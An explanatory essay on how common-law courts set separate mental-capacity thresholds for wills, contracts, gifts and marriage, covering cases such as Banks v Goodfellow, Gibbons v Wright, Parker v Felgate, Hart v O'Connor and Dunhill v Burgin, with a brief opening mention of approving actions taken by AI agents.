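# Legal capacity thresholds for wills, contracts, gifts and marriage, and what they suggest for approving AI actions

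## Why the law tests capacity separately for each act

Capacity is the mental ability the law requires for a person's act to be legally valid. In common-law countries, each kind of act has its own capacity threshold, which is what a person must be able to understand and weigh for that act to be valid. A court deciding whether an elderly man made a valid will looks at what he could understand about that will. Its finding does not settle whether he had the capacity to sell his car or marry that same week.

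Courts have decided a long line of cases on the capacity needed for each of four acts: making a will, entering a contract, making a lifetime gift (one that takes effect while the giver is alive) and marrying. The thresholds matter most when illness, injury or old age leaves someone able to make some decisions but not others. Designers of AI agents (AI systems that pay, send or delete things on a person's behalf) now face a similar problem when they choose which actions a person must approve.

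### Status, outcome and function

A legal system can judge capacity by status, by outcome or by function. Under a status rule, a diagnosis or a court order removes capacity for all decisions. Under an outcome rule, a foolish enough choice is treated as proof that the person lacked the capacity to make it. Under a functional rule, a person has capacity to make a particular decision if they can understand it.

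Status rules have a long history in England. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, surveyed them in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1991). The law had at one time treated minors, married women and people of unsound mind as incapable. Under the Lunacy Act 1890, certain detained patients automatically lost control of their property, with no enquiry required into what they could do. Even in 1991, once the Court of Protection of that time had taken charge of a person's finances, that person could not legally deal with their own property, whatever their abilities. The one exception was a will, which they could still make if they understood enough.

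Status rules are easy to apply, and a stranger can often check a person's status against a record. But they can exclude people who have capacity and admit people who lack it. The jury rules of the time excluded a person who regularly saw a doctor for a mental illness, however sharp that person was, but did not exclude a severely handicapped person who lived at home without regular treatment.

If capacity depended on the outcome of a decision, somebody else would have to decide which outcomes are foolish, even under a rule meant to protect people. The Law Commission cited American and Australian research suggesting that doctors lean towards treatment, and so more readily find a patient competent when the patient agrees with them. In English law, capacity formally depends on understanding, and the quality of the decision is irrelevant, but in practice outcomes are still used as evidence. In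 *Kicks & Anor v Leigh* (2014), the High Court of Justice judge described an earlier will case, *Bray v Pearce*, in which the court expected a challenger to raise a real doubt about capacity, at least unless the will was irrational on its face. This use of outcomes seems defensible, because a strange decision gives a court reason to look harder, but the finding still has to rest on what the person could understand.

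The functional approach is now the general rule. At common law, according to the Law Commission, a person must at the relevant time understand in broad terms what they are doing and its likely effects. Judges and legislators then adapted this test piecemeal. In 1991, a voter had to be able to tell the candidates apart, and a witness had to understand the duty to tell the truth and the nature of an oath. The Australian Law Reform Commission similarly proposed that assessors consider a person's ability rather than the outcome the person wants, take available support into account, and accept that ability depends on the kind of decision.

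The law still sometimes relies on a person's status rather than their ability to make a particular decision. The Law Commission described compulsory admission to a psychiatric hospital as depending mainly on diagnosis and need for treatment, so it could apply to people who understood what they were refusing. The functional approach also has drawbacks. Someone has to assess the person afresh for each decision, and the Commission doubted that doctors applied a common standard in borderline cases. But under this approach, a person who cannot follow a mortgage deed can lose the right to sign it without also losing the right to marry or vote.

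### Gibbons v Wright

The classic statement of the functional approach comes from a family dispute over land in Hobart, Tasmania. Two sisters, Olinda and Ethel Rose Gibbons, owned the land with their brother's widow as joint tenants, a form of co-ownership in which the last survivor takes everything. In October 1944 each sister mortgaged her interest in part of the land to a solicitor for £10, and in December 1945 the sisters swapped their interests in the rest. These steps broke up the joint tenancy, so that each sister's third would pass under her own will instead of going to the survivor. Both sisters died in 1946, and the widow claimed all the land, arguing that they had been unable to understand what they signed.

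A jury considered the documents date by date and found that Ethel Rose could understand the deeds she signed in April 1943 and July 1944, but that neither sister could understand the mortgages of October 1944 or the transfer of December 1945. On appeal, the High Court of Australia said in *Gibbons v. Wright* (1954) that there is no "fixed standard of sanity" for all transactions. A person must be able to understand the nature of the particular transaction when someone explains it. Courts still cite this principle. The judges drew on an English case of the same year, about a man who married and made a will on one day, which said that a court cannot consider soundness of mind "in the air".

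They also applied the principle to the two sisters. Each had to be able to understand, if somebody explained it, that signing would change who ended up with the land. The last survivor would no longer take the whole, and each owner would instead have a third to leave as she wished. Neither sister had to follow the wording of a mortgage deed. Ordinarily a person need only be able to understand the general purport of a document. If the document is one step in a wider scheme, though, the person may need to be able to understand the scheme, and here the documents' only purpose was to carry out the scheme.

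The words about explanation make the threshold a matter of ability, so a person does not show incapacity just by signing in ignorance when nobody told them what the document did. The High Court of Justice drew that conclusion for English law in *Kicks*. A later English ruling that approved *Gibbons v Wright* limits the point. As the law firm Humphreys summarises that ruling, a person may need help to understand a transaction, but must have the insight to see that they need advice, and be able to find an adviser, instruct one and make a decision based on the advice.

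### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

For England and Wales, the opening sections of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 set out a functional test of capacity, referred to in the following chapters as the statutory test. The present Court of Protection applies it in cases about the care, welfare and money of living people.

Section 1 requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. It forbids treating a person as unable to decide before all practicable steps to help have failed, or "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The word "merely" allows an unwise decision to count as one piece of evidence among others, much as an irrational will does at common law.

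Under section 2 of the Act, a person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if, at the material time, they cannot make the decision for themselves because of an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. A finding of incapacity therefore applies to one matter at one time. The impairment may be temporary, so delirium counts only while it lasts. An assessor may not infer incapacity merely from someone's age or appearance, or from a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. If capacity is disputed, the court decides on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, so incapacity must be shown to be more likely than not.

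By requiring an impairment, the functional test retains part of the old status approach. A person with a brain injury who cannot make a decision may fall within the definition, but a person who has the same difficulty because they are badly informed or hopelessly indecisive does not. *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022) describes how, since the Law Commission's 1995 final report that led to the Act, some writers have come to suggest that mental capacity law may be inherently discriminatory.

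The details are in section 3 of the Act, under which a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it as part of making the decision;
- communicate the decision, by talking, sign language or any other means.

The section then makes the first two items easier to meet. A person understands well enough if they can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, such as one in simple language or with pictures. Holding the information for a short time may be enough, so someone who forgets a conversation by evening may still have made a valid decision at noon. Using or weighing the information is harder to define. It concerns people who can take in and repeat the facts but whose illness stops them from using those facts to decide. In *Bray v Pearce*, the judge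 thought an expert's report raised a real doubt about whether a woman with a paranoid disorder could do this.

Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other, and of not deciding at all. The list can be long, as the Court of Protection's *A Local Authority v AC & Ors (Consent to Marriage)* (2026) shows. AC, a 20-year-old woman with a moderate learning disability, had gone through an Islamic marriage ceremony in Pakistan in November 2024. Her mother, her grandmother and a family friend faced charges of forcing her into it, and the defence wanted its own expert to examine whether she had been able to consent. Mr Justice Hayden had to decide what AC would need to understand to agree to that examination. His list included the criminal case itself, the first expert's finding that she could not consent, the likely results of refusing a second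 assessment, the expert's duty to the court, and the chance that the defendants would obtain the report and then not use it. He endorsed a version in ten plain statements, including "The expert must tell the judge the truth, not pick a side".

AC could in principle have the capacity to consent to the examination but not to marry, or the reverse, because the two decisions require different information. The list for the examination is still demanding, since many adults with no disability agree to medical or psychological examinations after considering less.

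The definition of capacity in sections 1 to 3 applies only "for the purposes of this Act". The official Code of Practice lists wills, gifts, contracts, litigation and marriage as areas with their own common-law tests, set by judges in earlier cases. Judges dealing with those acts can adopt the statutory definition if they think it appropriate. Whether it should replace the older tests is disputed. The Law Society reports that the Law Commission has recommended replacing the older test for wills.

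### Void and voidable acts

Proving that a person lacked capacity does not automatically undo what they did. The act may be void, meaning it never had legal effect, or voidable, meaning it stands until someone entitled to do so has it set aside.

The widow in *Gibbons v Wright* lost her case because of the distinction between void and voidable documents. The jury found that neither sister could understand the crucial documents, and the trial judge concluded that the documents were therefore void. The High Court of Australia held that they were at most voidable, so only the sisters or their representatives could choose to undo them. The sisters never had, and their executor, who was also the solicitor who had taken the £10 mortgages, stood by the transactions. The widow was a rival claimant who merely stood to gain from the sisters' incapacity, so she could not make that choice for them.

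The court reasoned that a person who knows they are signing a contract has signed it, even if they cannot understand what it does. The contract is void only if the person did not know they were signing, as when someone writes their name while sleepwalking or in a frenzy. Otherwise it is voidable, which means the person who lacked understanding may have a ground for escaping it. This lets their side keep a deal that suits them and gives the other party some security in the meantime.

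Powers of attorney are an exception, and the court held them void if the person granting one could not understand the authority it gave. A power of attorney transfers no property and only authorises someone else to act. The judges suggested that if it were voidable, everything the agent had done could later be undone by proof of the agent's own misconduct, even if the outsiders who dealt with the agent had behaved fairly. This explanation is not wholly satisfying, since a void power does not protect those outsiders either. But the rule is settled, and the judges relied as much on long-standing legal authority as on this reason.

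A legislature can change whether a lack of valid consent makes an act void or voidable. In England, marriages contracted without valid consent before 1 August 1971 were void, but those contracted since then are voidable.

### Judging capacity before the act and after it

The same threshold is much easier to apply before a decision is made, because the assessor can talk to the person, try a simpler explanation, and wait for a better day. In *Local Authority X v MM*, a 2007 case that the judge in *Kicks* discussed, a local authority sought rulings that could affect what happened next to a living woman with paranoid schizophrenia. It asked the court to decide separately whether she had the capacity to conduct litigation, choose where and with whom to live, decide whom to see, manage her money and marry.

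In most private transactions, nobody checks capacity in advance. The Law Commission complained in 1991 that the common law had no simple and cheap way of resolving doubts about capacity, and that a definitive ruling often came only after the event, when it might be too late. *Kicks* is typical. Joyce Smith's house was sold in April 2010, and the solicitors paid the proceeds, £292,899.92, into an account belonging to her daughter and son-in-law. Mrs Smith died in December 2011, aged 85. Two of her grandchildren challenged the payment, which the daughter said was a gift, and the case went to trial in November 2014. On capacity, the grandchildren relied on medical notes from July and November 2009, months before the sale, and on the circumstances of the payment.

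A judge in that position has to decide whether a dead woman would have understood the gift if someone had fully explained it, and can no longer take the practicable steps that section 1 requires of a present-day assessor. Retrospective assessments can also concern living people. The defence expert in AC's case would meet her in person, but would have to work out what she could have understood in 2024 about marriage.

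Mrs Smith's grandchildren also alleged undue influence, which is pressure or abuse of trust that stops an act from being the person's free choice. Incapacity concerns what a person was able to understand, but undue influence can undo an act even if the person had capacity throughout.

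## Capacity to make a will

Testamentary capacity is the capacity to make a will, and a testator is a person who makes one. In England and Wales, the test for this capacity comes from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). Judges still apply it to disputes over a will after the testator's death, even if the testator signed the will after the Mental Capacity Act came into force.

In *Jennifer Baker & Anor v Diane Hewston* (2023), the High Court judge counted seven Court of Appeal decisions on the test in the previous twenty years. In the latest, the court allowed an appeal against a finding that a father had lacked capacity, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Hughes v Pritchard, Hughes and Hughes* reports. Trial judges in 2025 and 2026 have applied the test without changing it. One upheld the will of a 90-year-old man, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Jenkins v Evans [2025] EWHC 2438 (Ch)*.

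### Banks v Goodfellow

John Banks owned some cottages at Keswick, in the north of England, that brought in about £80 a year. He had been a patient in the county lunatic asylum in 1841. After his release he often believed that devils or evil spirits were chasing him. He also believed that Featherstone Alexander, a man who had been dead for some years, was still pursuing him, and any mention of the name made him violently excited. From September 1863 Banks had a series of epileptic fits, and his doctor considered him insane and unable to do business.

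The Queen's Bench judgment in *Banks v Goodfellow* also records the evidence that Banks had the capacity to make a will. On 2 December 1863, at Banks's request, his rent collector, Tolson, brought an attorney to see him. Banks fetched a will he had made in 1838 in favour of his sister, who had since died. He said he wanted to leave his property in the same way to his niece, Margaret Goodfellow, who lived with him. He then worked out what the cottages earned and offered Tolson a seven-year lease at £76 a year. When Tolson offered a cheque for part of the rent he owed, Banks refused it because there was no bank nearby. On 27 December Banks read the finished will two or three times and signed it.

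Banks died in July 1865. His niece died in 1867, unmarried and under age, so the property would pass to her heir, who was not related to Banks by blood. Banks's own heir-at-law, the relative who would inherit if there were no valid will, then challenged the will, but a jury upheld it.

The challenger asked for a new trial. He argued that the judge should have told the jury that a delusion could make Banks incapable even while dormant, if mentioning the subject would have brought it back. Two earlier decisions supported him. In these, the courts had held that the mind is a single thing, so a delusion on any subject makes all of it unsound.

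Chief Justice Cockburn, giving the court's judgment, rejected that rule. He said the courts in the two earlier cases had not needed it, because both testators had wild delusions on many subjects, including their own relatives. He reasoned that English law lets people choose who inherits because their affections and judgement will usually produce a better result than a fixed rule. For example, one child may be poorer than another, or a friend may have earned a reward. A testator needs enough mental power to weigh such things, and Cockburn saw no reason to take the right to make a will away from someone whose illness left that power intact.

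Banks's delusions about spirits and a dead man had nothing to do with his niece, so the court refused a new trial and the will stood. It was easy to defend because Banks was fond of his niece and she would have inherited his property without it. Cockburn warned that if a testator is shown to have had an insane delusion, a court should regard the will with great distrust, and even more so if it passes over close family.

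### The four requirements

Cockburn's test has four parts. A testator must understand the nature and effects of making a will, understand the extent of the property, and be able to appreciate the claims of people who might expect to benefit. The fourth requirement is that no disorder of the mind may distort the testator's feelings or judgement about those people, and no insane delusion may lead to gifts the testator would not otherwise have made.

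Cockburn wrote that a testator "shall understand" the act and the property, but the Court of Appeal held in *Hoff v Atherton* (2004) that the ability to understand is enough. The court said it would be absurd to demand proof in every case of what the testator actually understood when signing. Often there is no such proof, so a judge has to infer the ability from the other evidence.

To understand the nature of the act, a person must grasp that the document will pass their property to the people named in it when they die. Banks did, since he produced his old will and asked for another like it with a new beneficiary. A judge in 1810 warned that a man "in a torpid state" may easily sign a will that somebody sets before him. If such a man cannot grasp that his signature disposes of his property, he does not meet the requirement, however willingly he signs.

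A testator must understand the immediate effects of a will, but not its collateral consequences. In *Simon v Byford* (2014), a mother had previously left her shares in the family company to the son who was its main shareholder, to avoid deadlock between her children. Her new will divided the shares equally, which brought back the risk of deadlock. The Court of Appeal held that she had to understand who would get the shares, but did not have to understand the risk of deadlock or remember how much of the company anyone else owned.

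The requirement about property is also modest. In an older case that Cockburn quoted, the judge told the jury that a testator was competent if he could summon up his mind enough to know what he owned and who his natural beneficiaries were. Banks could do this well enough to price a lease. A woman would probably fail the test if she could not understand, even when reminded, that she owned her home, and she divided her savings as if they were all she had. But having the wrong figure for one of her accounts would not invalidate her will. In the High Court's *Fiona Burgess v Julie Elizabeth Whittle & Anor* (2025), the judge said that a simple mistake about people or property does not take away capacity.

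Harder disputes concern the claims of other people. In *Harwood v Baker* (1840), a dying man left everything to his second wife. Illness had made his mind so sluggish that he could not use it unless someone roused him. He may well have known that he was giving his wife everything, but the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal in such cases, asked whether he could also recall his other relatives, understand their claims and deliberately decide to exclude them. He could not, and the will failed. The same court applied the idea in *Battan Singh v Amirchand* (1948), an appeal from Fiji. It said that a will is invalid if the testator chose strangers because illness had made him forget his relatives' claims, even if he understood and approved every line of the draft.

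The testator does not have to satisfy those claims. In *Burgess v Whittle*, Elizabeth Rowell had been estranged from one daughter since 2009. In 2014 she made a will that left that daughter nothing and gave a third of the estate to the daughter's two sons, half of it in trust for the one who was autistic. Her dementia was at its very earliest stage, and the High Court accepted an expert's opinion that she knew who had a claim on her. In *Baker v Hewston*, a man named Stanley made six wills over about a decade, disinheriting one son, restoring him and disinheriting him again. He had a diagnosis of dementia for several of those years, but the High Court judge concluded that the changes had "more to do with his caprice than his capacity".

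### Delusions that shape the gifts

A testator can know what they own and who their children are, and still cut out a child because of a delusion. Cockburn's last requirement covers this case. The court has to compare the will with the one the testator would have made with a sound mind. If the delusion made no difference to the will, striking it down would only deprive a sick person of a right that everybody else has.

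The connection between the delusion and the will does not have to be explicit. Cockburn gave the example of a man who believes that people are persecuting him and makes a will that leaves out a child he ought to have provided for. Cockburn thought it reasonable to infer that the illness had influenced the will, even if the man had never named the child among his enemies. Cockburn's words also cover disorders other than delusions that might "poison his affections" towards the family. The judge in *Baker v Hewston* criticised a modern restatement of the test for mentioning only delusions.

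Delusions about family members are much harder to judge than Banks's belief in evil spirits, because they may sound plausible. In *Clitheroe v Bond*, a woman believed that her daughter had stolen from her, was a "shopaholic" and would fritter away any inheritance. She had said so consistently over time, and her medical records suggested that she had capacity. She left everything to her son. Stewarts' *Do delusions affect testamentary capacity* explains that in May 2021 the court held her two latest wills invalid, having found no factual basis for her beliefs.

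In *Ginger v Mickleburgh*, a 2026 trial decision, a father had left his four daughters a quarter of his estate to share, a concession the will-writer had suggested. According to the barristers' chambers 5 Stone Buildings (2026), he signed a letter soon afterwards accusing his daughters of conspiring with their mother to have him detained in a psychiatric hospital, sell his home and steal his belongings. Claire Cox, whose firm acted for the daughters, reported that the court recognised how his serious mental illness had affected his decisions about the will.

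The judge in that case had some evidence of what Michael would have done if he had been well. Michael had never made a will before, because he intended his daughters to inherit under the intestacy rules, which distribute property when someone dies without a will. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Testamentary Capacity and Mental Illness* reports that this persuaded the judge. The judge gave little weight to a power of attorney Michael had signed in 2018, because the test of capacity for that document is different.

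### The California rule and Eyford v Nord

The first part of California's statutory test, Probate Code section 6100.5, is close to *Banks*. It requires enough mental capacity to understand the nature of making a will, to understand and recollect one's property, and to remember and understand one's relations to living descendants, spouse, parents and anyone else whose interests the will affects. Under the second part, a person is not competent if they have a mental health disorder with delusions or hallucinations that lead them to leave property in a way they otherwise would not have.

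Californian courts, like English ones, therefore ask whether a delusion affected the gifts, but a challenger must also prove a disorder. JD Supra (2021) bases this on *Eyford v Nord*, a California Court of Appeal decision of the same year. In February 2016 Kay Pearson, who died later that year at 90, signed a trust leaving her whole estate of about $2 million to St. Jude Children's Research Hospital. She left nothing to her estranged son or her two granddaughters, with whom she had generally been close until her last years. According to Lake County News' *Estate Planning*, she wrongly believed that her heirs were stealing her money and jewellery. The granddaughters challenged the trust under the second part of section 6100.5, which the court applied although the document was not a will.

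The trial court focused on Pearson's belief that her granddaughters "wanted her out of the way in order to get her money", and held that nobody had proved it was a delusion. On appeal, the granddaughters argued that the court should have treated all of her several false beliefs about them as delusions. They lost again, and Justia's *Eyford v. Nord* reports that the appeal court found substantial evidence that she had no mental health disorder when she signed.

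The ruling also narrows what counts as a delusion. A belief that a testator draws from existing facts is not an insane delusion, even if it is irrational or unfounded, according to Yazdchi's summary for the California Lawyers Association, *Eyford v. Nord*. The appeal judges warned against confusing "mere unreasonable opinions" with mental derangement, in a passage John O'Grady quotes in *Grandma can amend trust despite false beliefs*.

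Kay Pearson and the mother in *Clitheroe v Bond* both disinherited relatives whom they wrongly accused of theft, but only Pearson's gifts survived. The evidence in the two cases differed, so the law may not explain the whole difference in outcome. But the Californian rule seems generous to suspicious testators, because almost any family has some real event, such as a missing ring or a question about money, on which a false belief can rest. The rule protects the freedom to be unfair to one's family, but it also lets some wills stand that illness may have shaped. Delusion is also hard to define on medical grounds. *Elusive Lucidities*, an article on the Californian doctrine, points out that psychiatrists have debated and revised their descriptions of it for a century.

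### Simple wills, complex wills and poor memory

A person may have the capacity to make a simple will but not a complex one. In *Hoff v Atherton*, an elderly woman with dementia changed her main beneficiary from her godson to her neighbour. The solicitor who drew up the will neither met her to discuss it nor read it to her, though another solicitor read it over when she signed. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding that she had capacity. She knew what she owned and the will was straightforward, so she needed no further explanation. Some people would lack the capacity to make a more complicated will unless somebody explained it to them.

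Complexity makes each of Cockburn's requirements harder to meet. A widow with a house, a savings account and two children has little to remember. If she owned several businesses, had children from two marriages and wanted to put the property in trusts, she would have to keep track of more assets and competing claims, and the effects of the document would be harder to understand. In *Capacity and the Potential Consequences of Getting it Wrong*, Stefan O'Grady (2026) describes the standard for a simple will as not especially difficult to meet, but explains that California courts apply the standard for contracts, which is stricter than section 6100.5, to complex trusts.

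Even so, a testator can have capacity without understanding the will as a lawyer would. Cockburn approved an American judge's direction that it is enough to understand the elements of the will and the disposition of the property "in its simple forms". The same judge observed that most people have thought about who should inherit their property long before they see a lawyer. Because the subject is familiar, a person may still be able to deal with it after new business has become too difficult.

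That familiarity also helps explain why poor memory is not the same as incapacity. Cockburn quoted another American case where the court accepted that a testator might forget the names of people he had known well and repeat questions that somebody had just answered. He needed a "disposing memory", meaning that he could recall his property, the people he might leave it to and how he wanted to divide it. In *Simon v Byford* the Court of Appeal said more broadly that capacity depends on the potential to understand and should not be equated with a memory test.

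Eva Burns signed a will in July 2005 and died in 2010 aged 89, leaving two sons. Solicitors Journal's *Intended with capacity, executed without* presents the Court of Appeal's 2016 decision in her case as a possibly surprising example of how someone with a poor and failing memory can still make a valid will, particularly a simple one. Memory loss invalidates a will only if the testator can no longer remember something they have to weigh, as in the warning about forgotten relatives in *Battan Singh*.

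### Parker v Felgate

Ordinarily a testator needs capacity when signing the will. But weeks may pass between the testator's instructions and the finished document, during which the testator's condition may deteriorate badly. *Parker v Felgate* (1883) provides an exception for such cases.

A woman gave her solicitor instructions for a will in July. Kidney failure then put her into a coma, and by 26 August she had lost testamentary capacity. On 29 August someone roused her, rustled the will in front of her and told her what it was. She said "Yes" when asked whether she wanted a lady in the room to sign it for her. She died on 2 September, and members of her family contested the will.

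Sir James Hannen, the judge, told the jury that any one of three states of mind at the time of signing would be enough:

- she remembered everything she had arranged with her solicitor;
- she did not remember it all, but could have answered intelligently if someone had put each clause to her;
- she could no longer think the matter through, but understood that she had settled it with her solicitor and was accepting his document as carrying out her instructions.

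The jury found that she did not remember her instructions and could not have understood the clauses one by one, but that she did understand she was signing the will for which she had given instructions. The will was therefore valid. She had been able to weigh her relatives' claims in July, but could not have done so on 29 August. Hannen added that if the solicitor had put in clauses of his own only because he believed she would approve of them, those clauses would fail unless she had given instructions for them or later approved them.

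The most thorough challenge to the rule came in the Court of Appeal in *Perrins v Holland* (2010). Robert Perrins had multiple sclerosis and by early 2000 could no longer read or write. On 5 April 2000 he gave instructions for a will leaving everything to Anne Dooney, his carer, whom he wished to marry. He did not sign it until 26 September 2001. The trial judge found that he had capacity when he gave the instructions but not when he signed, and upheld the will under *Parker v Felgate*. Perrins's son David, who relied on an earlier will in his own favour, appealed.

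David's lawyers called the rule illogical because, in the Law Gazette's summary, it meant treating a dead man as having had a capacity he lacked when he signed. They argued that if a valid will needs both capacity and a proper signature, the two should exist at the same time. The Court of Appeal saw some force in this but kept the rule. Judges had upheld wills on this basis for more than 250 years. The law also favours people's freedom to leave their property as they choose, and a testator who has lost capacity will have no other chance. The court considered it enough that a properly signed will expressed what the testator wanted when he had full capacity, and that he had not since revoked it.

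David had a stronger argument based on the delay. Instructions may be provisional, and after a long gap a person could sign a first thought as a final will when they are no longer able to reconsider it. The draft had gone unsigned for more than a year, and Dooney had told the solicitors that one or two matters in it were unclear or unsatisfactory. By September 2001 Perrins did not recall his instructions.

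The Court of Appeal relied on the trial judge's findings of fact. Before Perrins signed, a member of the solicitors' firm had summarised each clause of the will, which was less than two pages long. Perrins understood the summary and agreed to each part, and his wishes had not changed. This met Hannen's second alternative, which does not require the testator to remember the instructions. A 2017 High Court judgment states the rule more narrowly and includes among its conditions that the testator remembered having given instructions, which Perrins might not have satisfied.

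The rule is easiest to accept when only a few weeks separate the instructions from the signature, as in *Parker v Felgate* itself. After eighteen months, much depends on whether a judge can work out if a dead man had changed his mind. The legal costs of settling that question had exceeded the value of the estate before the appeal began. The estate's only substantial asset was a lease worth about £195,000.

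Later in 2010 a High Court judge extended the rule to transactions that take effect during a person's lifetime. Mental Health Law Online's *Singellos v Singellos (2010) EWHC 2353 (Ch)* records that Mrs Singellos had capacity when she instructed her accountant. When she signed the many documents, she understood only that she was carrying out those instructions, but the judge declared the documents valid.

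## Capacity to make a contract

If a court strikes down a will, the people named in it lose a gift they had hoped for, but the other party to a contract may have paid money, handed over goods or turned down other offers because of it. A couple who have sold their flat to buy a house can suffer badly, through no fault of their own, if the purchase collapses because the seller turns out to have dementia. In contract cases, English courts therefore consider what the other party knew as well as what the person whose capacity is in doubt could understand.

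In *Incapacity*, a contract textbook chapter, McKendrick (2022) describes a conflict between judges' wish to protect people with limited capacity and their wish to protect those who deal with them in good faith. He finds that modern law gives more weight to protecting those who deal in good faith. Courts in England, New Zealand and the United States have disagreed about how far that protection should go.

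### The English rule

English judges originally treated a contract with a person of unsound mind as void, because two minds had never agreed. They then barred people from using their own insanity to escape a contract. The modern rule, a compromise between these positions, took shape in the nineteenth century.

In *Molton v Camroux* (1848), a person of unsound mind had bought an annuity (a regular income in return for a lump sum) from a life assurance society that sold annuities in the ordinary course of business. The court thought that a fair purchase should stand if both sides had completed it and the buyer had seemed sane, but it would not say that every contract made in good faith is valid.

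The Court of Appeal stated a broader rule in *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892). A defendant who wants to escape a contract on the ground of insanity must prove that he was incapable and that the other party knew it. It is now generally accepted, as Lady Hale explained in *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), that a contract can also be set aside if the other party ought to have known he was incapable.

Under *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), a Privy Council decision on appeal from New Zealand, the rule first requires that the person was unable to understand the general nature of the agreement. This is close to the standard in *Gibbons v Wright*, so a man selling his home would need to be able to understand that he was giving it up permanently in return for a price.

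If the person could not understand that much, the court turns to the other party's knowledge. The possible results are as follows.

| Could the person understand the general nature of the contract? | Did the other party know of the incapacity, or ought they to have known? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | The contract is binding |
| No | No | The contract is binding, unless a person of sound mind could also escape it, for example because of undue influence |
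| No | Yes | The contract is voidable by the person or their representative |

A person can therefore be bound by a contract they had no capacity to make. Lawyers for the motorcyclist in *Dunhill* defended this rule by citing the objective theory of contract, under which people are bound by what they reasonably appear to have agreed, whatever they privately intended. Hale accepted that the rule is consistent with that theory. A buyer often cannot tell that a seller has dementia, just as they cannot see the seller's private reservations.

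McKendrick limits the rule to people whose property is not under a court's control.

### Hart v O'Connor

For a few years, New Zealand had a rule that better protected people who lacked capacity. It came from *Archer v Cutler* (1980), a dispute between two neighbours. The buyer needed the seller's land to solve a problem with access to his own. The seller suggested $15,000, but he offered $17,000 because he thought it would be fairer. The judge later found two things the buyer had not known: a well-informed seller would have expected at least $24,000, and this seller had advanced senile dementia and could not understand the bargain.

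Under *Imperial Loan* the seller would have been bound, but the New Zealand judge released her. He held that a contract is voidable if the other party knew of the incapacity or if the bargain was unfair. He relied on the low price, the seller's lack of independent legal advice, and the difference in bargaining power between a seller with dementia and a buyer without it.

*Hart v O'Connor* tested that rule. Jack O'Connor, aged 83, was the sole trustee of his father's estate and farmed its land in partnership with his brothers. He agreed to sell land to Hart at its market value, set by a named independent valuer. Hart did not know that O'Connor was of unsound mind. Members of O'Connor's family, including one of his brothers, asked the courts to undo the sale. The New Zealand Court of Appeal followed *Archer v Cutler*, found the agreement unfair and set it aside.

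The Privy Council restored the sale. In the judgment, which McKendrick reproduces, Lord Brightman separated two meanings of "unfair". A contract may be unfair because of how one side obtained it, for example by undue influence. He called this procedural unfairness. It may also be unfair because its terms favour one side, which he called contractual imbalance. A court can presume procedural unfairness when the imbalance is extreme, but imbalance alone does not release a person of sound mind from a contract. Lord Brightman thought it illogical for imbalance to release someone whose unsoundness of mind was not apparent.

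Hart had done nothing wrong. O'Connor's own solicitor had proposed the terms, and Hart had no reason to doubt that O'Connor was getting careful advice. The Privy Council never decided whether the terms were unfair, because on its view of the law their fairness did not matter.

### Necessaries

Under the English rule, a customer with severe dementia may be able to set aside any purchase from a shopkeeper who knows of the condition. If shopkeepers responded by refusing to serve such customers, the customers would go without food or heating. Section 7 of the Mental Capacity Act reduces this risk by requiring a person who lacks the capacity to contract for necessary goods or services to pay a reasonable price for any they receive.

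The Act defines necessaries as things suitable to the person's condition in life and to their actual requirements at the time of supply. A winter coat is probably necessary for someone who has none, but probably not for someone who already has four. The customer must pay a reasonable price for necessaries, rather than the agreed price, whether or not the supplier knew of the incapacity. A plumber who charges a confused man £900 to mend a tap may recover only what the work was reasonably worth.

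A contract for necessaries also binds a child, although a child can set aside most other contracts. American law makes an exception for necessities too, according to the legal publisher Nolo.

### Dunhill v Burgin

People often rely on professional advice when deciding whether to make a contract. If the advice is badly wrong, the decision may look much simpler than it is. The UK Supreme Court considered whether a person's capacity then depends on the decision as the advisers presented it or on the decision the person actually faced.

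In June 1999 a motorcyclist, Mr Burgin, hit Ms Dunhill as she crossed a dual carriageway in South Yorkshire. She suffered a severe head injury. Her lawyers brought a claim limited to £50,000, which came to court in January 2003. One of her witnesses to the accident did not arrive, the two sides negotiated, and she settled for £12,500 plus costs. Her later advisers valued the claim at over £2,000,000 if Burgin was fully liable. His side valued it at about £800,000, and the settlement was less than 2% of that.

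In 2009 she asked the court to set the settlement aside. Everyone agreed that she needed the capacity to conduct the proceedings, and that without it she should have had a litigation friend, someone to run the case on her behalf. Burgin also conceded that she could not have conducted the larger and more complicated claim that her lawyers should have brought. He argued that this was irrelevant because, in the case as her lawyers had framed it, her hardest task was to accept or refuse a sum of money.

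The High Court judge agreed with Burgin and held that nobody had rebutted the presumption that she had capacity. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It reasoned that approving a settlement required her to know what she was giving up, and that she did not have "the faintest idea that she was giving up a minor fortune".

The Supreme Court also found for Dunhill. Hale reasoned that, on Burgin's argument, Dunhill would have lacked capacity if she had received good advice, because she would have faced the full claim, and also if she had represented herself without advice. She would have had capacity only if bad advice hid most of what was at stake. Hale concluded that this could not be right, and that a claimant must have the capacity to conduct the claim she actually has.

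She also relied on the wording of the court rules, which require a litigation friend for the whole proceedings, from the start. A case may change course many times as evidence comes in, so it would make no sense to test a litigant's capacity again at each decision. Even though capacity depends on the particular act, courts must therefore still decide what that act includes. Here the act was the whole claim, and the choice made one morning at court was only part of it.

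Dunhill could still have lost the case. A settlement is a contract, and under *Imperial Loan* it would have bound her, because nobody suggested that Burgin knew or ought to have known of her incapacity. She was not bound because a rule of court made any settlement of a claim by someone in her position invalid without a judge's approval. Her lawyers had shown the settlement to a judge only as a courtesy, which did not count as approval.

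Burgin's lawyers warned that many cases insurers had thought closed would be reopened, and said that Dunhill should sue her former lawyers instead. Her side replied that a negligence claim would be worth less, because a court would discount it for the chance that her original claim would have failed. The court also could not have awarded her regular payments. Hale said that policy arguments do not answer legal questions, but she thought the rules were clearly meant to protect people who lack capacity from their own mistakes and those of their legal advisers.

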